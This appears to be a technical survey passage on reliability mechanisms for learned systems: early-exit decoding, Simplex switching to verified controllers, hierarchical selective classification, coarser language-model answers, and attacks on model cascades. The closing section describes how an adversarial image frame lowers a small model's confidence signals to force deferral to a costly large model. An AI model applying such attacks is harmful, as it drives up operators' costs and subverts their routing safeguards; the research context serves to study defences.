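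Early exits are riskier in long answers because each token becomes part of the input for the next. In *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026), a 24-layer model generated every token from layer 12. The text stayed coherent for a median of about eight tokens, and perplexity rose from 1.70 to 178. A system that exits early while generating text needs to return to the full network often enough to keep the text coherent.

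Newer language models may also be able to skip fewer of their layers. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) let models exit once an intermediate layer closely matched the final one, and accepted an accuracy loss of about five points. On a general-knowledge test, Llama 2 could skip 4.69% of its layers and Llama 3 only 0.18%, although OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a newer model, could skip 7.26%. Wei and colleagues looked for layers that agree with the final answer, because their goal was to save compute, whereas the layers that help against a misleading prompt are those that disagree with the final answer.

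## Switching from a learned controller to a verified one

A fallback controller for a moving machine has to take over at whatever speed and position the machine reached under the first controller, whereas a fallback fraud model can score the next payment normally after a bank feed fails. Even a perfectly reliable emergency brake can't prevent a crash if it takes over two metres from a wall and the vehicle is moving too fast to stop. The system therefore has to switch while the fallback can still work, which is usually before anything has gone wrong.

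The standard design for this switch is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. An advanced controller, such as a trained neural network, runs the machine in normal conditions and performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. Engineers have proved that a simpler, lower-performing baseline controller keeps the machine safe if it takes over while the machine is within a known range of states. A decision module checks each command from the advanced controller and switches to the baseline if the command would take the machine outside that range. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student can drive as long as the instructor is still able to prevent a crash.

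The proof covers only the baseline and the decision module. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, engineers can therefore change the advanced controller without repeating the proof. The decision module needs accurate measurements of the machine's position and speed, and a model of how the machine moves. It doesn't need the advanced controller's confidence, so it avoids the calibration problems of model cascades.

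### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains every state from which the baseline controller can still keep the machine safe. A state is everything that determines how the machine will move next, such as its position, speed and heading. Many states are harmless now but not recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not crashed yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

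Formally, let b(s) be the baseline's command in state s, and let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the machine executes command a. The recoverable set R is the largest set that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

if s is in R, then f(s, b(s)) is in R.

Once the machine is in R, the baseline can keep it there indefinitely. The decision module accepts a command a from the advanced controller only if f(s, a) is also in R. The safety argument relies only on these two facts, which together ensure that the machine stays in R whichever controller is running.

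The set of recoverable states depends on what the baseline controller can do. A car can stop, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving but can circle somewhere safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a harder case, an artificial pancreas for people with diabetes. Its baseline can only turn off the insulin pump, which doesn't remove insulin the patient has already received. A state is therefore recoverable only if the patient's blood sugar will stay above the danger level after the pump stops.

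Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance, which makes each check fast. For complicated machines, this is often impractical, and the calculated set can be much smaller than the real one. Alternatively, the decision module can simulate the baseline while the machine runs and check that it reaches a known safe condition, such as standing still. This works better for complicated machines, but the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it goes.

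### The latest safe switching point

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its baseline controller brakes at 5 m/s², but the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the car keeps its speed during that time. From a speed of v, it needs this many metres to stop:

0.3v + v² / (2 × 5)

| Speed | Distance before the brakes respond | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
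| 10 m/s | 3 m | 10 m | 13 m |
| 20 m/s | 6 m | 40 m | 46 m |
| 30 m/s | 9 m | 90 m | 99 m |

At 20 m/s, the car is recoverable at 46 metres if the baseline takes over immediately. The decision module has to switch a little earlier because it checks the car only every 0.1 seconds, and the advanced controller might accelerate between checks. If the car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², it could travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 m/s before the next check. It would then need 47.3 metres to stop. The module can therefore accept any command at 49.3 metres or more. Below that distance, it has to assume maximum acceleration and switch.

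A module that simulates the actual command can sometimes wait longer before switching. If the command is to hold the current speed, the car can safely continue for one more step at 48 metres. These distances leave no gap between the stopped car and the obstacle, so a real system would add a margin.

### Ground-collision avoidance

Some F-16 fighters carry a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The pilot takes the place of the advanced controller, and the baseline is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The system continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take, compares it with a terrain map, and starts the manoeuvre when the predicted path would come too close to the ground.

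Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS then took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. They put avoiding interference above preventing collisions because a pilot can turn the system off. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn it off, leaving them with no protection.

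To find out when an activation would seem premature, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used the results to decide that the system should activate less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre would still work. Pilots can also select smaller safety buffers for low flying, which give less protection.

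### When to switch back

In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stayed off until a person turned it on again. Switching back automatically lets the machine resume its normal performance, but it requires a stricter condition than switching to the verified controller. The rover that Phan and colleagues simulated shows why.

The rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and must stay at least 0.2 metres from obstacles. From top speed it needs another 0.2 metres to brake, plus 0.01 metres to allow for blind spots between its sensors. At that speed, the baseline controller takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The learned controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover covers at top speed in five time steps of 0.1 seconds.

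If the rover used the first condition for both switches, it would count as recoverable after braking to a stop 0.25 metres from a rock, because a stationary rover needs only 0.21 metres. The decision module would return control to the network that had just driven the rover towards the rock, and would soon have to switch again. The same flapping affected Bing's overload controller. Hobbs and colleagues note that in a machine it can also wear out moving parts and make the ride unpleasant.

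Engineers call a gap between two such thresholds hysteresis. The baseline must also be able to move the system from one threshold to the other, so Phan's rover turns to a random safe heading and drives until it has enough room.

The gap can also be a period of time. For the artificial pancreas, the decision module simulates the learned controller and returns control to it only if doing so would not trigger another switch within a set period. Another option is a dwell time, a minimum period for which the baseline stays in control. Auto GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

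The size of the gap doesn't affect the safety proof, because the decision module still checks every command after control returns to the learned controller. It can affect performance, although Phan and colleagues found that the exact size made little difference in their tests.

Some systems avoid abrupt switches by changing the advanced controller's command just enough to keep the machine recoverable. This gives smoother control but usually takes more computation.

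### Retraining the learned controller

Returning control to the learned controller is of limited use if it will make the same mistake again, so Neural Simplex retrains it while the baseline runs the machine. The learned controller keeps producing commands, but the machine doesn't execute them. A simulator predicts the result of each one, and the training penalises those that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set.

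Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points. The baseline controller took over in 456 runs, which allowed about 71,000 training updates. They then tested the learned controller without the baseline from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it reached the target in 865 runs and issued an unrecoverable command in 100. After retraining, it reached the target in 970 runs and issued an unrecoverable command in 8. Ordinary training on three million more samples helped less than these 71,000 updates. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other courses.

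For the artificial pancreas, the researchers deliberately started with a poorly trained controller, which reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, the controller did not reach an unrecoverable state in any test run.

A controller cannot learn to avoid dangerous commands if they are missing from its training data. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained controllers to balance a pendulum. When they replaced each unrecoverable command with the baseline's safe one and trained only on the replacement, the resulting controllers issued an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 test runs. When they kept the dangerous commands as penalised examples, the controllers issued none.

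### Checking a plan instead of proving the baseline

For some machines, engineers can't find a baseline that they can prove safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement by checking the baseline's plans while the machine is running. Each time step works as follows:

1. The advanced controller outputs one command.
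2. The baseline adds a sequence of commands that should leave the machine permanently safe.
3. The decision module simulates the complete plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and executes its first command, which came from the advanced controller.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module executes the next command from the last plan that passed.

Mehmood and colleagues proved that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers output, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the decision module accepts only safe replacements. Under these conditions, the module always holds a safe plan.

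A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, but the advanced controller would never run. A second theorem gives three conditions under which the advanced controller always stays in control. The advanced controller's commands must always be recoverable, the baseline must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module must accept every safe plan. Real systems rarely meet all three conditions, so engineers have to measure how often the module intervenes in tests.

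In one simulation, 12 robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The module rejected the proposed plan ten times, yet every robot reached its target. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

In the second case study, Mehmood and colleagues simulated groups of F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The baseline consisted of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which they adapted from encounters between two aircraft to larger groups. The table gives the smallest distance between any two aircraft, which Black-Box Simplex had to keep above 1,500 feet.

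| Number of aircraft | Networks alone | With Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone kept the aircraft much farther apart by sending them on unnecessarily long detours. Black-Box Simplex let them fly closer to their intended routes. With 15 aircraft, the stored plans produced a flight pattern that nobody had programmed, resembling a roundabout.

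Computing time could limit the method. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the system made a decision every two seconds. At that rate, a single processor could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for all 15 aircraft before the next decision. Longer plans would need faster code or more processors. Without either, the aircraft would remain safe but follow their stored plans more often.

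### The cost of switching early

Musau and colleagues note that a decision module that always chose the baseline would be perfectly safe but would waste the advanced controller's performance. A very cautious module can behave almost the same way. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) tested the trade-off on a simulated delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of a planned path.

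Their baseline used pure pursuit, a standard method that steers towards a point further along the path, and they limited it to 0.5 m/s. They combined it with a fully trained neural controller and with one whose training they had stopped early. The table shows the results on a square track. For comparison, it includes regulated pure pursuit, a conventional controller that slows down for bends and near obstacles.

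| Controller | Largest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Fully trained network alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained network with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Poorly trained network alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Poorly trained network with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Regulated pure pursuit | 0.734 m | 0.949 m/s |

Simplex kept the robot within the one-metre limit with either neural controller. But on this track the robot was hardly faster than with the baseline controller alone, and it strayed further from the path.

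The dwell time explains much of this. After each switch, the baseline stayed in control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest it had needed to settle in simulation. At 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about 6.2 metres in that time. The sides of the track were 7.5 or 10 metres long, so after a switch at one corner, the baseline drove most of the way to the next.

On a smoothly curved track, the fully trained network rarely, if ever, needed the baseline. The combined system averaged 0.543 m/s there, compared with 0.498 m/s for the baseline alone.

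Jäger and colleagues suggest estimating the recoverable set less cautiously and allowing some returns before the full dwell time has passed. But in their comparison, regulated pure pursuit, a simpler, conventional controller, stayed within the limit on this task at almost twice the speed of the Simplex systems. Thirty simulated runs don't prove that it always would, but engineers should try a better conventional controller before building a switch around a neural one.

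### When the guarantee fails

The safety proof applies to a model of the machine, and the real machine may behave differently. Suppose the road in the earlier example is slippery and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s² instead of 5. If the baseline takes over at 49.3 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 49 km/h. On a dry road with a distance sensor that reads five metres too high, it hits the obstacle at about 15 km/h.

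Engineers can allow for such errors by designing for the worst case. If the decision module is always set for slippery roads, it has to switch to the verified controller at 90.5 metres, which is 41 metres too early on a dry road. Better protection against a wrong model therefore reduces performance whenever the model is right.

The path-tracking study shows how hard it is to know the worst case. Jäger and colleagues estimated their recoverable set from almost 1.2 million simulations on random paths. In that set, the baseline never let the robot stray more than 0.681 metres from the path. On the square track, the robot strayed up to 0.936 metres, only six centimetres within its limit, because the simulations had not covered such sharp corners.

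A decision module can also check every state possible within stated error limits, instead of one predicted path. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven robots in about two milliseconds. But when the robots' speeds were uncertain, the range of possible positions grew over time, because a stored plan's fixed commands don't correct for drift. The method also depends on assumptions about how anything else moves. In tests with one-tenth-scale race cars, Musau and colleagues assumed that an opponent would briefly keep its speed and direction, so a sudden swerve could make the check's result wrong.

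A failed sensor can make the baseline dangerous. If an F-16's navigation system reported the wrong orientation, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors the systems it relies on and doesn't activate if one has failed, which leaves an unconscious pilot without protection.

Perception is likely to be the hardest part as machines start to use large general-purpose models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the last layer of protection around such models. Their October 2026 research agenda starts with tasks whose results engineers can check independently, such as writing formal specifications. Researchers would next learn to combine evidence about separate parts into a case for the whole system, and then certify complete autonomous machines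 with Simplex-style switching. They consider full verification of general-purpose models a distant goal and argue that safe deployment shouldn't have to wait for it.

They also warn that thresholds chosen through testing, such as a limit on a model's uncertainty, provide evidence of safety but don't guarantee it. Even a formally correct decision can be wrong if the system misdescribes its surroundings. If a vision model misses a pedestrian, the decision module may calculate that the road is clear and never switch to the brakes. Giving the decision module a separate sensor would help only if that sensor detected the pedestrian.

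## Giving a coarser answer

A driving system that can't reliably distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian may still identify a person ahead with high confidence, which is enough reason to brake. Giving a less specific answer can keep a system reliable without a second model. For a classifier, this adds almost no computation, because the system can derive the coarser answer from the probabilities it has already computed.

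Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, give the example of a model that looks at a brain scan and assigns a probability of 33% to each of three malignant tumour types. A system that answers only when a single type passes a threshold above 33% would reject the scan, even though the model's probabilities add up to a 99% chance of a malignant tumour.

### Climbing the class tree

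The method needs a tree of classes. The leaves are the most specific labels, and each parent covers everything below it. The classifier gives probabilities only for the leaves, so the system calculates each parent's confidence by adding up the probabilities of the leaves below it. Goren and colleagues apply temperature scaling first, because errors in the leaf probabilities can accumulate in the sums.

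The system starts at the likeliest leaf and climbs from parent to parent until the confidence reaches a threshold. Suppose a classifier's likeliest label for a photograph is "beagle":

| Answer | Summed confidence |
|---|---|
| Beagle | 40% |
| Hound | 65% |
| Dog | 90% |
| Mammal | 98% |
| Animal | 100% |

With a threshold of 60%, the system answers "hound". With 85% it answers "dog", and with 95% "mammal".

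If the photograph shows a beagle, all five answers are true, so raising the threshold can never turn a right answer into a wrong one. An older rule, Max-Coverage, doesn't guarantee this, because it picks the most specific class above the threshold anywhere in the tree. Suppose the most likely leaf is "beagle" at 35%, ten dog breeds including the beagle add up to 58%, and three cat breeds add up to 42%. With a threshold of 30%, both rules answer "beagle". At 40%, climbing gives "dog", but Max-Coverage gives "cat", because a class of three breeds is more specific than a class of ten.

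Climbing can also lose detail unnecessarily. If one cat breed has a probability of 30% and ten dog breeds have 7% each, the climb starts at the cat breed. With a threshold of 60%, it passes "cat" and stops at "mammal", even though "dog", at 70%, meets the threshold.

### Measuring accuracy and detail

Hierarchical risk is the share of answers that are neither the true leaf nor one of its ancestors. A system could reduce this risk to zero by answering "animal" every time, so a second measure has to account for the lost detail. The hierarchical coverage of an answer v is

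coverage(v) = 1 − log(number of leaves under v) / log(number of leaves in the tree)

The logarithms come from entropy, with every leaf treated as equally likely. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, an answer that narrows them to 10 gives two thirds of the possible information, since 1 − log 10 / log 1,000 = 2/3.

| Classes still possible | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 100 | 33% |
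| 500 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0% |

A system's coverage is an average over its answers, so it can hide large differences between them. An average of 67% could mean that every answer leaves ten candidates, or that two thirds of the answers are fully specific and the rest are empty. The assumption of equal likelihood also matters. If nearly every insect in a trap is a fly, the user learns very little from the answer "fly", however many other insects the tree contains.

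### Comparison with abstention

Plain abstention is the special case in which the tree has only a root and leaves. Suppose a system is confident about 70 of 100 photographs and gets three of those 70 wrong. If it abstains on the other 30, its coverage is 70% and its hierarchical risk is 3%. If it instead gives each of those 30 a broader answer that carries one third of the possible information, and one of these broader answers is wrong, coverage rises to 80% and risk to 4%.

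Hierarchical risk counts an abstention as a correct answer, because the root is always an ancestor of the true class. In the example, abstention has a risk of 3%, but 4.3% of the 70 answers that people receive are wrong.

Since neither system is better on both measures, Goren and colleagues varied the threshold and compared the average risk over all levels of coverage. Across 1,115 image classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, climbing lowered this average by 14.94% compared with abstention, but only the climbing rule used temperature scaling. When both used it, climbing lowered the average by 12.51%, compared with 11.09% for Max-Coverage. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having intermediate answers rather than from the rule for choosing them.

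The gain was also much smaller, at 4.71%, when the researchers weighted mistakes by severity, so that calling a Labrador a golden retriever counted for less than calling it a snake. This suggests that climbing mostly removes small mistakes, such as confusing two breeds.

### Choosing a threshold for a target accuracy

An operator usually wants a certain accuracy and doesn't care which threshold achieves it. The procedure for finding the threshold uses a set of labelled images:

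1. For each image, find the lowest threshold at which the climb gives a true answer. If the likeliest leaf is already right, this is zero. If the "beagle" above is really a poodle, "hound" is wrong too, so the threshold has to be just over 65% for the system to reach "dog".
2. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest.
3. For a target accuracy of 95% and n images, take the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 999 images, this is the 950th.

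This procedure's guarantee allows for chance variation in the labelled set. By the paper's formula, with 5,000 images and a target of 95%, the true accuracy will be within about half a point of the target nine times out of ten. With 500 images, the margin is about 1.6 points.

The table shows the average coverage over the 1,115 classifiers, each with 1,000 random sets of 5,000 labelled images. DARTS, a 2012 method, searches for the most specific answers at a required accuracy.

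| Target accuracy | Coverage with climbing | Coverage with DARTS |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 88% |
| 95% | 76% | 74% |
| 99% | 40% | 22% |
| 99.5% | 26% | 13% |

The average accuracy with climbing was within 0.02 points of each of these targets. High accuracy requires coarser answers, though. Coverage of 76% is equivalent to narrowing 1,000 classes to about five each time, while 40% is equivalent to narrowing them to about 63.

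Like *RouteNLP*'s guarantee, this one holds only if new inputs resemble the labelled ones. Goren and colleagues drew both from the same collections, so their results don't show how well the threshold works in fog or with a new camera.

### Which kinds of training helped

Goren and colleagues also compared pairs of classifiers with the same architecture but different training. The table's first column gives the median relative reduction in average risk over all levels of coverage, and the second gives the median relative gain in ordinary accuracy.

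| Training | Reduction in average risk | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (matching images with captions) | 38.1% | 7.9% |
| Pretraining on a larger ImageNet collection | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Training partly on images without full labels | 19.0% | 4.1% |
| Distillation (learning from another model's outputs) | 11.7% | 1.5% |
| Training on adversarial images | 5.9% | 0.9% |

They conclude that better accuracy can't explain all of this improvement. The two columns are hard to compare directly because one measures errors and the other right answers. If a classifier starts at 80% accuracy, a relative gain of 7.9% cuts its errors by almost a third, so accuracy could account for most of CLIP's advantage. For the larger ImageNet collection, the same calculation gives an 8% cut in errors, much less than the 19.5% reduction in risk.

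CLIP models are trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, so the amount of data may matter more than the captions. They also needed a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels. With that layer, they did 45% better on average than when they chose labels by matching images to text. Fine-tuning models to predict the lowest class shared by two images improved results by only 3–5%.

### Insects in a camera trap

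Mahfoud, Chiavassa and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery*, applied the idea to field recordings from four grassland sites in Germany. Their dataset has about a million images from 1,801 videos, with 34 classes on five levels. Level 1 separates insects from arachnids, and the deeper levels separate groups such as beetles, wasps and hoverflies.

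Unlike the ImageNet system, this one gives each class its own confidence score, so a parent's score is not the sum of its children's. Coverage also has a simpler definition, the share of images that get an answer at a given level. The table shows the range over levels 2 to 5 because the threshold does not apply to level 1.

| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 93–98% | 80–87% |
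| 0.6 | 93–96% | 82–87% |
| 0.9 | 77–89% | 85–92% |

As expected, raising the threshold increased accuracy and reduced coverage, but the trade-off was modest. Even at a threshold of 0.9, between 8% and 15% of the answers were wrong.

Results for individual groups show why the threshold did not help more. At a threshold of 0.6, the system was cautious about earwigs, naming an order for only 16% of the images. For Sepsidae, a family of small flies, it gave a family-level answer for 95% of the images and was right for only 13%. Over 99% of the mistakes were other families in the same parent group, so answering one level higher would have corrected nearly all of them, but the system's confidence in the family was above the threshold.

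Giving an answer one level broader would hardly have helped with leaf beetles and their relatives. The collection contained only four specimens, all different in appearance, two for training and two for testing. The model got every test image wrong, although 73.5% of them passed the threshold. Only 3.5% of its wrong answers were other beetles, so the broader answer would usually have been wrong too. *H²EDL* (2026) notes a related problem in existing benchmarks, where a single coarse decision often largely determines accuracy at the most specific level. If the model chooses the wrong branch at that point, its broader answers are also wrong until they reach a class that covers both branches.

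The broadest answers can also be unreliable. Accuracy at level 1 was 98.8%, but the model recognised only about 16% of the arachnids. Because arachnids made up 829 of the 76,384 test images, answering "insect" every time would have scored 98.9%.

### Coarser answers from language models

Language models have no fixed tree of answers, so the system has to generate the coarser versions. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, did this by sampling several answers and asking a model what the answers had in common. When they asked ChatGPT for a professor's date of birth, it gave three different wrong dates, all in the correct year, 1958.

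They tested the method with PaLM 2, an old Google model, on 12,452 questions that had correct answers at about three levels of detail each. The medium-sized version was wrong on 50% of the questions when it answered normally. Letting it reply "I don't know" lowered this to 35–37%, and so did combining samples. But combining samples left only 7% of the questions unanswered, compared with 20% for one version of the "I don't know" method, and gave a correct but coarse answer to 20%, compared with 5%.

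Some of that advantage may come from guesswork. Yona and colleagues point out that a model can guess from a Russian-sounding name alone that someone was born in Russia.

A long answer needs finer control because it mixes certain and uncertain claims. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) splits the answer into claims and removes the unreliable ones, which sometimes leaves no claims at all. It uses labelled examples to set the cut-off so that everything left is correct with a chosen probability. Removing a claim can take away a step that a later claim depends on, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) filters for coherence as well as accuracy.

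*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a method that generalises uncertain claims where possible and deletes them only as a last resort. The language model splits its answer into claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below a confidence threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and rates those too. The system keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, and the model combines the resulting claims into a new text.

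The measure of information is almost the same as in the image study. The database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 1 − log 20,313 / log 12,352,844 = 0.39, and "born in England" scores 0.28. Replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

Across five models, generalising claims instead of deleting them lowered the average risk over the range of coverage by 21% on biographies and 13% on questions from other subjects. A smaller test on ten biographies written by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, also compared generalising with longer reasoning. A claim counted as unsupported if an automated checker found no evidence for it on Wikipedia.

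| Method | Unsupported claims | Information kept | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 80.9% | 100% | 109 s |
| Long reasoning | 79.3% | 100% | 231 s |
| Short reasoning, threshold 20% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 281 s |
| Short reasoning, threshold 50% | 70.9% | 83.6% | 281 s |
| Short reasoning, threshold 80% | 64.2% | 75.8% | 281 s |

Generalising helped much more than longer reasoning, though both added a similar delay. But with a threshold of 80%, the checker still found no support for almost two thirds of the claims, so the model's stated confidence was far too high. An operator therefore has to use labelled examples to set the threshold. When the researchers set thresholds on the general questions and applied them to the biographies, the risk roughly matched the targets, though less closely than on the general questions.

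In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) estimate uncertainty from repeated answers. They sampled 100 answers per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, grouped those with the same meaning, and had GPT-4o write progressively broader statements to cover more of the groups. They report that the resulting answers were more accurate than GPT-4o's own, which scored 38.2% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The comparison is uneven because the small model's answers were vaguer and GPT-4o helped write them.

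### The cost of lost detail

A coarse answer is useful for a decision if everything it covers calls for the same action. "Malignant" is enough for an urgent referral because all three tumour types need one. A forager cannot decide whether to eat something from the answer "a mushroom", so the system should abstain or defer to an expert.

A tree that separates edible from poisonous mushrooms would help, but a fixed threshold could still be dangerous. If the model assigns a total probability of 96% to several edible species and 4% to a deadly one, "edible" passes a 95% threshold, even though few people would accept that risk of dying. The coverage formula doesn't account for such consequences. It gives as much credit for telling two edible species apart as for telling an edible one from a deadly one.

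In text, a coarser answer can lose almost all its useful detail. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims at a requested level of confidence. It changed a birthday of May 8, 1994 to "the year 1994", and at a higher confidence level to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". The second rewrite is useless, and it isn't really a broader version of the original claim. Goren and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b why a friend had stopped replying after an argument. At a threshold of 75%, the possible reasons were reduced to "Your friend may be experiencing an emotion."

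They also tested whether people would find the generalised texts more useful, mostly using language models as judges. In 100 pairs, the judges preferred the generalised text 58 times and the original 21 times, with 21 ties. A human who rated 30 of the pairs agreed with the majority of the judges on 25. For GPT-5.2, the most accurate of the five models, the judges preferred the original 12 times and the generalised text 3 times. Its original answers often had no more errors than the generalised ones, so removing detail often didn't make them more accurate. Twenty pairs per model is a small sample, but the results suggest that generalising helps most with models that make many mistakes.

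Partial credit can score a vague but correct answer only slightly above a specific but wrong one. *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning* (2026) scores an answer by how many ancestors it shares with the right one. If the path to the right answer is animal, insect, beetle, ladybird, then "beetle" scores 0.86 and "weevil", a different beetle, scores 0.75. The difference may matter a lot more to a gardener than that gap suggests, since ladybirds eat pests and many weevils are pests. The paper uses the score only as an extra training signal, alongside plain right-or-wrong labels.

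### When the tree doesn't fit

Mahfoud and colleagues built their tree from biological taxonomy, the number of available images and visual similarity. A farmer might prefer one that separates pests from pollinators. Taxonomy also places some lookalikes far apart. Hoverflies resemble wasps, and the model labelled 5.6% of hoverfly images as wasps. But hoverflies are flies, so the lowest class that covers both is "insect". If a system moves up the tree because it can't distinguish the two, its answer loses almost all the detail that either label would have given.

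den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, avoid this by allowing several classes in one answer, at different levels of the tree. Among the sets that meet a required probability of containing the true class, their method aims for the lowest value of

number of classes named + β × number of leaves they cover

Suppose "insect" covers 30 leaves and β is 0.1. "Wasp or hoverfly" scores 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 and "insect" scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the system chooses the pair, which has the lower score. With β at 0.01, the scores are 2.02 and 1.3, and it answers "insect". The method also lets a class have more than one parent, so a hoverfly could belong under both "fly" and "pollinator". In a preliminary user study, people preferred these mixed sets to ordinary lists of specific labels.

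Under distribution shift, a model's probabilities can be wrong at every level of the tree, and a better tree doesn't correct them. Summing the probabilities of dog breeds helps when a blurred photograph makes the model confuse one breed with another, because the total for "dog" may hardly change. It doesn't help when the model shifts probability to the wrong branch. In the tests by Su and colleagues described earlier, classifiers that had learned only broad categories were also overconfident on unfamiliar subtypes.

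A system that climbs the tree also can't detect when an object belongs outside it. The softmax classifier described earlier has only animal classes, so its confidence in "animal" would sum to 100% even for the bicycle. No threshold can catch this mistake, so the system needs a separate detector for such inputs.

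## Deliberate attacks on the switch, and what can be guaranteed

Most of the switches described so far depend on a number calculated from the input, such as a small model's confidence, so an attacker who controls the input can try to control the switch. They can attack a cascade just by changing whether the large model runs, whereas fooling a large model used alone requires making it give a wrong answer.

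An attacker can make the system defer too often or too rarely. Too much deferral sends easy inputs to the large model, so the operator pays for unnecessary computation, though the answers stay as good or get better. If the system defers too rarely, the small model handles hard inputs, which lowers the cost but makes the answers worse. An operator who monitors only cost or only accuracy will miss one of these attacks.

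### Forcing deferral

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Deferral*, attacked cascades that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. One cascade paired a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 32-billion-parameter one, and the other paired a small and a large Gemma model from Google. They set each threshold so that the cascade deferred a fixed share of clean pictures, then added the same patterned frame to every test picture. They kept the picture inside the frame readable because an attacker who wants the large model's answer needs that model to see the question properly.

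The table shows the small models' average confidence on MMMU, a test with questions from many academic subjects. Inverse perplexity is 1 divided by the perplexity of the whole response.

| Deferral signal | Gemma, clean | Gemma, attacked | Qwen, clean | Qwen, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen answer | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Inverse perplexity | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
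| Agreement between five sampled responses | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The attack lowered all of these signals without targeting any one of them, so an operator can't avoid it just by switching to another on the list. At most thresholds, the cascades sent nearly every attacked question to the large model. Ordinary blur hardly changed the deferral rate, which fits the earlier finding that natural corruption often lowers confidence too little.

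The attack gives the attacker better answers. In a Gemma cascade that normally deferred 10% of questions, the attack raised accuracy from 74.4% to 89.7% on one test and from 40.2% to 55.1% on MMMU. Paying customers therefore have a motive to use it, which is unusual for an attack on a classifier.

The operator's loss follows from the cost identity. At the earlier prices of 1 and 10 units, a cascade that defers 10% of its inputs uses 2 units per input. An attacked input uses 11, or 5.5 times as much. The ratio is only 2.75 for a cascade that defers 30%, so an attacker can take away more from a cascade that saves more in normal use. Still, if one input in twenty carries the attack, the first cascade's average rises only from 2 to 2.45 units.

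A frame designed on one set of questions also worked on the other two sets. JPEG compression weakened the attack more than adding noise or reducing the range of colours did, but none of the three restored normal behaviour. Liu and colleagues needed access to the small model's internal scores to design the frame. Their transfer tests changed the questions or the large model but kept the same small model, so they don't show how well the attack works on a small model that the operator keeps private.

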